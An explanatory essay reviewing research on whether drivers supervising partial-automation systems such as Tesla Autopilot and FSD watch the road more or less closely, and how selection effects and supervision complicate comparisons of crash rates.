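# Do drivers who supervise driver-assistance systems become more attentive, and what does that do to the safety statistics?

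## What a supervising driver does, and the two questions in dispute

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed for long stretches while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla sells two of the best-known versions: Autopilot, which mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles turns, junctions and city streets. Ford, General Motors, BMW, Nissan and other makers also sell such systems. Some people who study these cars think that a driver who fears a software mistake watches harder than usual, while others think that watching a machine that rarely errs makes almost anyone inattentive. This disagreement matters for interpreting the safety statistics, because a crash rate for such a car measures the software and its human supervisor together.

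### Who does what at Level 2

Partial automation is usually called Level 2, a label from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels numbered 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system continuously steers and controls speed, and the person in the driver's seat does the rest of the driving. In a plain-language chart of the levels, SAE (2022) tells that person to "constantly supervise" the features, and counts anyone using them as driving, even if their feet are off the pedals. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), likewise describes the Level 2 driver in its *Levels of Automation* as "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle, whereas a Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no human driver within its service area.

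The level records what the manufacturer intends the driver to do and does not measure the software's skill. Tesla makes this point in *Article 39*, a safety case for FSD that it prepared for European regulators. A system can handle complex city streets and still be Level 2 if its design requires a person to supervise it. FSD is now such a system. Version 15, which began to reach American cars in November 2026, still requires the driver to watch the road at all times, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

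Phil Koopman, an independent safety analyst, explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 2 system is not required to warn the driver of a problem. The driver is supposed to notice it unaided. A car may roll towards a red light without a chime or a message, and the only safeguard may be that the driver is watching.

### One drive, from switching on to taking over

*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter in the European edition of Tesla's owner's manual, describes the routine for using the system (FSD). Before using FSD for the first time, a commuter in a Tesla Model 3 watches a tutorial video and passes a short quiz. To start a trip with FSD, the driver enters a destination and presses a scroll button on the steering wheel, and an icon on the touchscreen turns from grey to blue. The car then follows the road, changes lanes without asking for confirmation, turns at junctions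 and stops for lights.

The driver now does little steering or pedal work but still has to make many judgements. Tesla tells drivers never to predict whether the car will stop at an intersection or continue through it, and leaves them to decide whether it should stop. In practice, the driver has to work out what the car ought to do next and compare that with what it is doing. The screen helps only partly, since Tesla warns that its picture of the surroundings may leave out things the software takes into account.

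A driver monitoring system uses a cabin camera to track whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If the commuter keeps glancing at a phone, the touchscreen shows a warning until their eyes return to the road. If the camera cannot see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the car displays a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. A driver who keeps ignoring these prompts gets escalating warnings, and then the system shuts off for the rest of the drive. If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and slows to a stop. Tesla calls a shut-off for ignored warnings a strikeout. Five strikeouts suspend the feature for a week, but each one lapses after three and a half days if no other follows.

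Makers differ a good deal in how soon their systems warn the driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research institute that American insurers fund, gives its standard in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). A system should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver's disengaging. It should add a third kind or begin to slow the car before 20 seconds, and must be slowing the car by 35. When a test driver looked away and held a foam block in both hands, the Lexus Teammate system began its alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven of the 14 systems that IIHS tested did not give two kinds of alert in the first 15 seconds, and 11 of the 14 earned an overall rating of poor. (The two Tesla systems ran software that predated a recall in December 2023.) Even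 10 seconds is a long time on the road, since a car at 110 km/h covers about 300 metres in it. This kind of monitoring can therefore interrupt a long lapse but can do much less about a short one.

The monitoring rules also change. Version 15 of FSD made the camera monitoring less strict in its faster driver profiles, while the Dutch vehicle authority approved a version with earlier warnings, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which cites a report by the news site Electrek. American and Dutch drivers of the same car may therefore face quite different pressure to pay attention.

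A camera can establish where a driver's eyes point, but people can miss things they are looking at, so gaze is useful but indirect evidence of attention. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews the evidence on "looked but failed to see" errors, in which a driver pulls out in front of a motorcycle or car that was in plain view.

The last step of the drive is the takeover, when the driver resumes control by pressing the brake, pressing the scroll button or turning the wheel. Sometimes the system forces a takeover, with a chime and a message that it is aborting, for example when something obscures a camera. Often the driver acts first. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) reports interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and an earlier version of FSD, and anticipated failure was among the reasons they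 mentioned most for taking over. They also took over because a passenger was uneasy, because the car had chosen the wrong route, or because they enjoyed driving. Nordhoff recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91 per cent of the respondents were men, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts. Still, the variety of reasons shows that the number of takeovers is a poor measure of software errors. For example, when a driver switches FSD off before a construction zone, nobody learns whether it would have coped.

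### Attention, complacency and missed errors

Supervising a driver-assistance system requires vigilance, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. They distinguish it from alertness, a general readiness to react, so a driver can be wide awake and still monitor the road poorly. They also distinguish it from sustained attention, which involves heavier and more constant processing. A long, empty highway calls for vigilance, while rush-hour traffic in a city calls for sustained attention. FSD operates in both settings, and a finding from one may not apply to the other. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection, or the slowing of responses, as a monitoring task goes on.

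Complacency comes instead from experience with a machine that works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire on the subject, lists the elements most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs badly as a result. The norm is hard to set because a driver who checks a reliable system less often than an unreliable one may be behaving sensibly. Such a driver is complacent only if they watch less closely than the real failure rate warrants.

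Drivers cannot see that failure rate, however. Koopman gives the example of a car that stops at only half of all stop signs, which keeps its driver ready to brake at every one. If the car stops correctly 999 times in a row, hardly anyone will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth sign. Those 999 stops feel conclusive to the driver, but at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about one in 330.

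The vigilance effect is the contrary hypothesis that supervising imperfect automation makes a driver more attentive than driving by hand does. The comparison is with ordinary manual driving, including its daydreaming and phone use. Recent Teslas also monitor drivers during manual driving. Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning* describes a camera-based alert that switches on when the car has travelled above 20 km/h for a minute without FSD in control, though the driver can turn it off for the current drive. Comparing FSD with manual driving in such a car may therefore mean comparing two monitored drivers.

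Attention matters to safety because it helps drivers catch the software's errors. A dangerous error is a software mistake that would cause a crash if nobody intervened, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous errors that the supervising driver fails to correct in time. If the software in a fleet makes 200 dangerous errors in a year and the drivers correct 196 of them, the miss rate is 2 per cent and there are four crashes. Koopman points out that a safe drive can turn fatal within seconds, while a supervisor whose mind has wandered may need tens of seconds to understand the situation again. Some errors, such as a sudden swerve, may leave even an attentive driver too little time to react. The miss rate depends on the kind of error and the driver's skill as well as on attention.

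### From crashes and miles to a crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Twenty crashes in 100 million miles is 0.2 crashes per million miles, or one crash every 5 million miles. Tesla prefers to report miles per crash, where a higher number is better, and in October 2026 it reported about 6 million miles per major collision with FSD on. To compare two groups, analysts often divide one group's crash rate by the other's to get an incidence rate ratio (IRR). An IRR of 0.5 means the first group's rate is half the second's.

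Tesla defines a major collision as a crash that fires an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset, and it assigns the crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the last five seconds before impact. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The difference matters for supervision because if a driver takes over eight seconds before a crash, Tesla counts it as a crash in manual driving. To get the figure for the average American driver, Tesla divides a federal estimate of all miles travelled by an estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one vehicle had to be towed. A car can need towing even if no airbag fired, so the two figures count slightly different kinds of crash.

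A fair comparison also needs similar drivers, cars and roads, and making one can take a lot of work. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo has to report bumps that an ordinary motorist would never mention, so the researchers read the incident narratives and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, only 22 per cent of 736 reported automated-vehicle crashes met that standard. By that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate, and its cars had no supervising driver who could have contributed to the result.

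Crash rates for supervised cars are also hard to compare because drivers choose when to switch the system on. In North America in 2025, Tesla recorded 63 per cent of FSD miles on highways, compared with about 46 per cent of manual miles in Teslas with modern safety features. Koopman derives from Tesla's baseline that crashes are roughly three times as frequent per mile off the highway as on it. At a ratio of three, FSD's overall crash rate would be about a sixth lower than the manual rate even if FSD made no difference to safety on either kind of road, because more of its miles are on highways.

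This is a selection effect, a difference between two rates that arises from which drivers, cars, roads or moments fall into each group. Tesla addresses the example above by comparing rates within each class of road. The average American car is more than 12 years old, and Tesla accounts for this by comparing Teslas with other Teslas. It acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Koopman suspects that FSD drives the easier miles, citing reports that it switches off in sun glare, which is hard for human drivers too. People who pay for FSD may also drive more or less safely than other owners.

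### The two questions, and who argues about them

The first question is whether drivers pay more or less attention when supervising than when driving by hand. Researchers can study this with cameras, eye-trackers and response times. The second is what one can infer from a supervised crash rate, given whatever the driver contributes to it. Answering the first question does not answer the second. Drivers might pay less attention when supervising and still crash less, if the software makes few enough dangerous errors. Or they might watch so well that the crash rate stays low even though the software would be unsafe alone.

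Tesla, which makes the most widely discussed system and holds most of the data on it, says that its drivers stay attentive and that FSD is safer than manual driving. It credits the result partly to driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over. IIHS is not convinced that partial automation has any safety benefit. Its president, David Harkey, classed it as a convenience feature, like power windows or heated seats (IIHS, 2024).

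Human-factors researchers, who specialize in how people work with machines, mainly study what happens when an operator becomes a supervisor. One such group, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, worked with IIHS on a month-long study of drivers in Volvos, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Independent safety analysts such as Koopman focus more on the published numbers. Koopman examined Tesla's November 2025 report and concluded that a like-for-like comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving without it, and that readers could not tell which from the report.

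## The case that supervising makes drivers more attentive

Early users of FSD often compared supervising it to sitting beside a learner driver, which helps explain why supervision might sharpen attention. People who have driven by hand for twenty years are used to arriving safely, and their minds wander. Someone supervising imperfect software has reason to expect a mistake at any moment and will be held responsible if there is a crash. A camera also monitors them, and they no longer spend effort on staying in the lane. For the vigilance effect to be real, they only have to watch the road better than they would when driving by hand.

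### Four reasons to watch harder

Fear is the most familiar of the four. A driver whose car has swerved towards a parked van expects something similar to happen again but can't tell when. If fear keeps drivers attentive, attention should be highest with new and erratic software, rise after each fright and fall as frights become rare. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of an Autopilot user who had come to trust the system too much and felt like a passenger, until the car hit some debris and the scare ended that feeling.

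Legal and personal responsibility should be a more lasting motive. At Level 2 the driver is responsible for the software's mistakes however good the software becomes, so this motive need not fade as errors become rarer. But a person driving by hand is responsible too, so responsibility can explain why a supervisor would watch as closely as a manual driver. For it to make supervisors watch more closely, they would have to fear an error they did not make and could not foresee more than they fear one of their own. That is plausible, since people teaching a teenager to drive may feel the same way, but it needs evidence.

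With cabin cameras, drivers can get warnings and lockouts for inattention long before any crash. If these penalties make drivers more attentive, they should reduce distractions a camera can detect, such as long glances at a phone, but hardly reduce daydreaming. The benefit should also increase with stricter monitoring, and much of it should disappear when the comparison is with a manually driven car whose camera is also on. Tesla's gaze and fatigue data are relevant to these predictions. Tesla's older steering-wheel sensor was a much cruder check, which drivers could satisfy by keeping weight on the wheel, wherever they were looking. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), some Autopilot users reported that the system had shut itself off while they were supervising it.

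Finally, automation frees the small but constant share of attention that a driver needs to hold a lane and a following distance. The driver can then look further ahead, check the mirrors and watch the neighbouring lanes. If so, drivers should scan more widely, mainly those who know the system well enough to leave the steering to it. One user described having time to notice whether a passing truck was too close. Another used the time to count drivers on their phones, and estimated that about one in ten were.

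Drivers may direct the freed effort to something other than the road. They can relax about lane-keeping only if the software does it reliably, and reliable software gives them less reason to be afraid. One system is therefore unlikely to provide the full benefits of both freed effort and fear, and the interviews with Tesla users support this.

### How Tesla picked and warned its first users

Tesla launched FSD Beta, the test version of the city-street system, in October 2020. According to Nordhoff and colleagues, Tesla first gave access to chosen owners, such as YouTubers and presidents of Tesla clubs, and later to drivers with a high safety score, which Tesla calculates from data on how an owner drives. About 160,000 people had access by the time the researchers wrote. In its email to participants, Tesla warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to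 keep their hands on the wheel, pay extra attention and not become complacent. It added that their cars would send it driving data, which it would use to confirm that they still qualified.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was blunter when the company released version 9 of the beta in 2021. He wrote on Twitter that there would be unknown issues, "so please be paranoid". Consumer Reports' *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards* quotes that message and describes owners' videos in which cars missed turns, scraped against bushes and headed for parked vehicles. Jake Fisher, who ran the magazine's car testing, objected that asking people to pay attention was not enough and that Tesla should monitor them in real time. At the time, only some new Teslas had their monitoring cameras switched on. If the early users were unusually attentive, that was probably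 due more to fear and a sense of responsibility than to cameras.

Tesla explained how it calculated the safety score, but Michael Barnard could find no explanation of why it used one. In *Tesla's FSD Safety Score Is Finding Out Who Will Tolerate FSD*, an October 2021 opinion piece in CleanTechnica, he guessed that the company wanted people with easy daily routes and calm drivers who would put up with a slow, hesitant car. Meanwhile, owners were trying to game the score. Whatever Tesla's reasons, selecting drivers by score changes what their crash record means.

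Suppose Tesla owners driving by hand average one major collision per million miles, and the owners with the highest scores have one per two million. If the high scorers then get software that neither helps nor harms them, their crash rate with it on will still be half the average for all owners, an IRR of 0.5, although nobody has become more attentive. An analyst could remove this selection effect by comparing each owner's crash rate with FSD on to the same owner's rate when driving by hand.

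That would still leave the effect of when and where people chose to use the system. One beta user tried it at half past six on a Sunday morning to see how it coped with nobody around. Another said that FSD Beta demanded so much attention that they drove by hand when they did not want to think. Both habits flatter the software's record, since they give it quiet roads and alert supervisors. (Some enthusiasts did the opposite. One let an app pick random addresses in town and went looking for situations the car would get wrong.)

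So the beta programme was likely to have a good record even if supervising did not make drivers more attentive. Its drivers may well have paid closer attention too, because they had volunteered, Tesla had warned them strongly, and they could lose access. Those conditions were specific to the programme, so its record is a poor guide to people who now start using FSD after a tutorial video and a quiz.

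### What the users themselves reported

The fullest account of how supervising FSD felt comes from the same 103 interviews that Nordhoff later used to study takeovers. Nordhoff and colleagues held the interviews, which averaged 78 minutes, over Zoom between February and June 2022. About 82 per cent of the respondents had both FSD Beta and Autopilot. On average they had used FSD Beta for eight months and Autopilot for 27. The researchers asked where people put their eyes, hands and feet with each system, whether they stayed fully attentive, and whether their habits had changed. One researcher then sorted the answers into themes and kept the themes that at least five people had raised.

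The table gives the number of respondents who raised each theme, not the number who would have agreed with it if asked. A dash means the researchers recorded no mentions.

| What respondents described | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| More awareness of the surroundings | 47 | – |
| Less workload | 73 | – |
| More workload | – | 25 |
| Less stress | 33 | – |
| More stress | – | 19 |
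| Greater readiness to take over | – | 31 |
| Taking eyes off the road, not monitoring | 46 | – |
| Mind-wandering, drowsiness or sleep | 15 | – |
| Driving hands-free for longer than allowed | 21 | 2 |

Users said FSD Beta was hard work. One counted 43 takeovers on an 11-mile round trip to the office. Another put their attention at 200 per cent of normal with FSD Beta and 80 per cent with Autopilot. Users described gripping the wheel with both hands when using FSD Beta, and 42 per cent said they held it at three and nine o'clock. With Autopilot, the most common position was at the bottom of the wheel.

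Many drivers kept a foot hovering over a pedal, often the accelerator, because the car tended to brake for no reason. This suggests that drivers prepare for the errors they have already experienced. A foot above the accelerator lets them respond quickly to a false stop, but it is no closer to the brake than in ordinary driving, and they would need the brake if the car failed to detect a pedestrian.

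The same group described very different behaviour with Autopilot. One person answered emails with their eyes off the road for 15 to 20 seconds at a time. Another said they had gone 44 miles on a freeway without looking up. A third worked on a laptop along a country road until the car entered a small town too fast and police pulled them over. Several hung weights on the steering wheel to fool the sensor. Respondents attributed these habits to having relaxed as Autopilot proved reliable month after month.

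This contrast is quite strong evidence for fear as a mechanism. Most respondents used both systems, so personality cannot explain why they were tense with one and lax with the other. Nearly as many people associated Autopilot with inattention (46) as with better awareness (47), as one would expect if reliable lane-keeping frees effort and leaves drivers to decide how to use it.

The contrast is weaker evidence for the vigilance effect itself. Autopilot was mainly a highway system, while FSD Beta also handled city streets, which demand more attention however the car is driven. Respondents were also largely comparing one Tesla system with the other, not with driving by hand. Drivers were not always attentive when driving by hand, either. The person who answered emails on Autopilot used to read the *Wall Street Journal* on a phone while driving a Honda Civic.

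People may also misjudge or exaggerate their own attentiveness, especially in front of an interviewer. The admissions about laptops and weights suggest that respondents were not just trying to look good, but they could still have been wrong about what they would notice. Nordhoff and colleagues say it is debatable whether drivers' ability to take over really improved. They also warn that early adopters may be more willing than other drivers to take risks.

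The road may also have mattered as much as the software. One respondent reported nodding off on long, empty highways while "using FSD", though the researchers categorized the remark under Autopilot.

### When drivers have a reason to watch

If the effort that automation frees can go either to the road or to a phone, the driver's instructions and motives should determine which. The main evidence comes from a 2014 review by De Winter, Happee and colleagues, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload and situation awareness*. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Drivers told to look for objects in their surroundings, or otherwise motivated to do so, had better situation awareness with automation than when driving by hand, but those who took up other tasks had worse awareness.

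This is good evidence for the freed-effort mechanism, because it shows that supervising can improve awareness under the right conditions, but it is less clear whether those conditions hold on a commute. An experimenter's instruction is recent and specific, and the participant knows that someone will check the result, so it is a stronger prompt than a warning that an owner read in a manual eight months ago. The review also has little evidence on Level 2. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) points out that it mostly covers cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, and highly automated cars.

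Telling people what to watch changes where they look more reliably than it changes what they notice. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that drivers whose priority is to hold a certain speed check the speedometer more often than drivers whose priority is to follow another car. But they also describe experiments in which researchers altered a traffic sign between two views of the same scene, and drivers missed the change even when told to look for it.

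Without a firm instruction, drivers may divide their spare attention between the road and other tasks. In a simulator study by He and colleagues (2022), which Vasta and Biondi include in their collection, people using partial automation spent more time than manual drivers looking both at cues to what the traffic would do next and at a side task.

### The mental work of supervising

Interviews depend on what drivers say about themselves, so researchers have also tried to measure the workload of supervising drivers, meaning the mental effort a task demands relative to what a person has available. They can ask drivers to rate it or give them a small extra task, such as pressing a button whenever they hear a tone. Slow presses suggest that driving leaves them little spare capacity.

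Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, used both methods with 16 people in a Tesla Model S on Dutch highways. Half were Tesla owners who knew Autopilot, and half had never used driving automation. Each drove by hand and with Autopilot, on the busy Amsterdam ring road and on a quiet, straight stretch. Responses to the tone were slower with Autopilot on, especially in complex traffic, and the researchers concluded that attentive monitoring takes more mental effort than driving by hand. But the newcomers rated the two as equally demanding, and the owners thought Autopilot was easier.

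This measurement is the most favourable to the view that supervisors work harder than drivers, but the test conditions also encouraged attention. A safety instructor sat in the passenger seat, participants heard repeatedly that they must remain attentive, and each test with the tone lasted only five minutes. The researchers could not check whether the extra effort went into watching the road, because their eye-tracking software failed and they got full recordings from only two people.

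A slow button press is also ambiguous because drowsiness slows responses too, as Lohani, Cooper and colleagues acknowledge in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (2021). Biondi and colleagues (2018) saw a similar decline in responses during partial automation but interpreted it as a sign of lower workload, the opposite of Stapel's reading. And a high workload is not always a good sign. Stapel and colleagues note that people made drowsy by an easy task may exert themselves to stay awake, which raises their workload. A driver fighting sleep could therefore get the same score as one who is carefully scanning every junction.

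Larger studies show no average difference. Lohani and colleagues had 71 people who were new to partial automation drive four different cars on highways in Utah, and measured their heart rates, the variation between heartbeats and their responses to a small vibrating device. The results were similar for supervising and manual driving, and a statistical test that can support a finding of "no difference" gave very strong support for one. The drivers were well rested and drove for 20 minutes at a time with a research assistant in the car, and the researchers caution that experienced users may respond differently.

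Vasta and Biondi then pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads. They found no significant difference in workload either, although drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things with the automation on. The workload result counts against the idea that supervisors are mentally idle, but it doesn't show that they generally work harder than people driving manually.

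Recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG) tend to suggest that supervising makes drivers less attentive. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, played sounds to 20 people in a simulator and found weaker brain responses during five minutes of partial automation than during manual driving. In another simulator experiment, *Mind the road*, several brain rhythms were stronger during automated driving, which the researchers attributed to lower engagement. However, simulators may be particularly unlikely to show the vigilance effect, because participants aren't afraid of crashing.

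In *From Driver to Supervisor*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive a prototype Volkswagen Golf by hand on a test track, supervise it at Level 2 and ride in it at Level 3, where they could relax unless the car asked them to take over. Each drive lasted about 17 minutes. Participants wore an EEG cap and heard occasional unexpected sounds, such as laughter or a helicopter. The brain's response to these sounds was about 27 per cent smaller at Level 2 than in manual driving, yet people rated the two as equally demanding. The researchers offer two explanations without choosing between them. Supervising may have used up capacity that would otherwise have gone to the sounds, or the drivers may have withdrawn their attention from the world outside.

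The experiment also nearly isolates the effect of responsibility. The car drove the same route in the same way at Levels 2 and 3, and only the driver's instructions differed, apart from one error that the researchers planted in the Level 2 drive. People found the drive more demanding when they had to supervise. In a related analysis of 23 drivers, people were sleepier at Level 3 than at Level 2 or when driving by hand (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*). Having to watch therefore seems to keep people more alert than being allowed to relax, at least for a quarter of an hour, though the planted error may have woken some of them up.

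That error is the closest any of these workload studies comes to testing whether supervisors catch the system's mistakes. About seven minutes into the Level 2 drive, a safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift slowly out of its lane to the right on a straight stretch. Six of the 30 participants missed it, although they had just been told to supervise constantly and the group rated supervising as no easier than driving. Some may have felt no urgency, because the drift was gentle and the track was a disused airfield. An MIT study of real Autopilot takeovers offers a better test.

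## The case that supervising makes drivers less attentive

Since the 1940s, psychologists who study monitoring have repeatedly found that people are bad at watching for something that seldom happens, even when they try hard. The failure of six people to notice the drifting Volkswagen is consistent with this research. If the findings apply to driving, a driver can miss a software error without being lazy, sleepy or on the phone.

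### Radar crews and the clock test

The research began with British aircrews who patrolled the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War, watching radar screens for hours at a time for blips from German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, describes these observers as highly trained and clearly motivated. They still missed more blips as a watch went on, so the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

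Mackworth built a simple substitute for the radar screen. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, about one a second. Occasionally it took a double step, which the person watching had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Later researchers saw a similar decline in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

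*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call during the session or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that carmakers' written warnings may not help much. Early FSD users did get plenty of feedback, because having to take over dozens of times on a short trip showed them whether they were watching closely enough. A driver whose car has made no serious error for a month doesn't get that feedback.

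People can miss more signals because they have become worse at distinguishing them from everything else, or because they have become more reluctant to respond when unsure. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of such judgements, separates these causes by counting false alarms as well as correct detections (hits). Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 2. If hits fall to 69 per cent and false alarms to 7 per cent, d′ is still about 2, so the person can tell signals apart as well as before but has become more cautious about responding. If hits fall to 69 per cent and false alarms stay at 16 per cent, d′ drops to about 1.5, a real loss of sensitivity.

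Much of the decline in laboratory tasks seems to come from growing caution. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop paying attention for a while, by looking away or daydreaming, and that such lapses are hard to tell apart in the data from the other two causes. In a car, a cautious driver might notice something odd but wait a moment longer before braking, while a driver having a lapse might not notice it at all. A cabin camera can detect some lapses but not caution.

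### Why effort does not prevent misses

The psychologists Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews concluded in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that continuous monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. They argued against boredom, which had long been the natural explanation for declining attention. People rated monitoring tasks as very demanding and finished them more distressed and less engaged than they had started. Blood flow in the brain also slowed as detection declined.

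This argument challenges the evidence for the vigilance effect, because it means that drivers can feel strained and still miss things. The FSD Beta user who reported being at 200 per cent of normal attention may have described the effort accurately but overestimated what it achieved. Stapel's finding that attentive monitoring takes more mental effort than driving by hand is also consistent with supervisors tiring. But Warm and colleagues showed only that effort is poor evidence of detection, not that a strained supervisor notices less than a relaxed person driving manually.

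Boredom probably still plays a part. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen had 117 people, mostly of student age, watch a 45-minute video of a partially automated drive and respond whenever an oncoming car crossed the centre line. Some heard occasional general-knowledge questions, some heard questions about the road scene, and the rest heard none. Overall, people detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on, but the general-knowledge questions lessened the decline.

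Neither overload nor boredom alone explains this result. Extra questions should have made people perform worse if they were only overloaded. Questions about the road should have helped most if people were only bored, but the road questions brought no such benefit. Mishler and Chen concluded that both depleted resources and disengagement contribute, and they suggested brief, infrequent breaks with an unrelated task. An occasional chat with a passenger might therefore help a supervising driver more than watching the road in silence.

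### The rarer the error, the easier it is to miss

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by having volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport baggage scans.

| Share of pictures containing a tool | Share of tools missed |
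|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, people gave up searching sooner. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) suspected that people had also got into the habit of answering "no", and found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that many misses remained in harder, more realistic searches even when people could correct them. In any case, a driver who brakes too late often can't correct the mistake.

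Mature driving software makes dangerous errors far less often than a tool that appears in one of every hundred pictures. Wolfe's figures can't be extended to a car, where an error unfolds over time and may be much easier to see, but they suggest that better software makes the supervisor's job harder. Better software can still make the car safer, even if drivers become much worse at catching its errors. Suppose a fleet's software makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year and the drivers miss 7 per cent of them, causing 70 crashes. If a new version makes only 20 such errors and the drivers miss 30 per cent, there are six crashes.

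Hazards are also rare in manual driving, so the low-prevalence effect applies there too. Automation strengthens the effect by handling routine hazards and leaving the driver to catch the few it mishandles.

### What automation leaves to the human

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators in industrial plants, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a job because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, which may be the hardest. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

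Bainbridge also argues that operators who rarely control a process by hand get out of practice, yet have to take over when something has already gone wrong. They may also understand the current situation less well than if they had been in control all along. Similarly, a driver who lets FSD handle every junction for a year gets little practice at junctions, but may have to take over at one the software can't manage. So her argument could hold even if supervising drivers watched the road perfectly. It may apply less strongly to cars than to industrial plants, since a driver often needs only to brake or steer, which most have done for years. However, a driver may have only a second or two to act.

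In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency as a result of how people divide their attention, and say it appears mainly when people have several things to do. In a typical experiment, participants steered a marker and managed fuel tanks on a screen while an automated system monitored engine gauges. They often missed the system's failures, but caught most of them when watching the gauges was their only task. People shift attention from a machine that seems reliable to whatever else needs it, and the habit gets stronger each time nothing goes wrong. Both experts and beginners do this, and neither instructions nor simple practice reliably prevents it.

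This account of complacency fits the Autopilot users who answered emails or worked on a laptop. It also distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, which can affect someone who is only watching. Cameras that stop drivers from using their phones should therefore reduce complacency more than they reduce the decrement.

### Hazards in simulated automated drives

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the decrement occurs in an automated car. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), a summary from the journal's publisher, gives the details. Twenty-two young adults spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself. They had to look at vehicles stopped at intersections and press a button on the steering wheel if one was in a dangerous position, a hazard the car could not detect. By the end of the drive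 they detected 30 per cent fewer hazards than at the start and tended to react more slowly. They also said the task was difficult and stressful, as Warm and colleagues would have predicted.

Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up experiment by the same team with 60 students. The simulated car travelled at 60 mph along a straight, foggy road. Every two or four seconds, depending on the group, a stopped car appeared for about a third of a second. About one in 19 of these cars was a hazard, sticking out 38 centimetres into the lane. Students were worse at detecting hazards in the second ten minutes than in the first, but their performance changed little after that. They also did worse when cars appeared more often or in less predictable places, which the researchers took as evidence that monitoring overloads drivers.

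Some of this decline may reflect changing expectations. One car in ten was dangerous in the practice drive, about twice the proportion in the main drive, so participants may have pressed too readily at first and then adjusted. False alarms also fell, which fits this explanation. The researchers replied that sensitivity had declined too, but they measured it with A′, an alternative to d′. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ falls as people become more cautious about responding, even when their true sensitivity does not change. The 2018 result is harder to explain this way because false alarms stayed level in that experiment.

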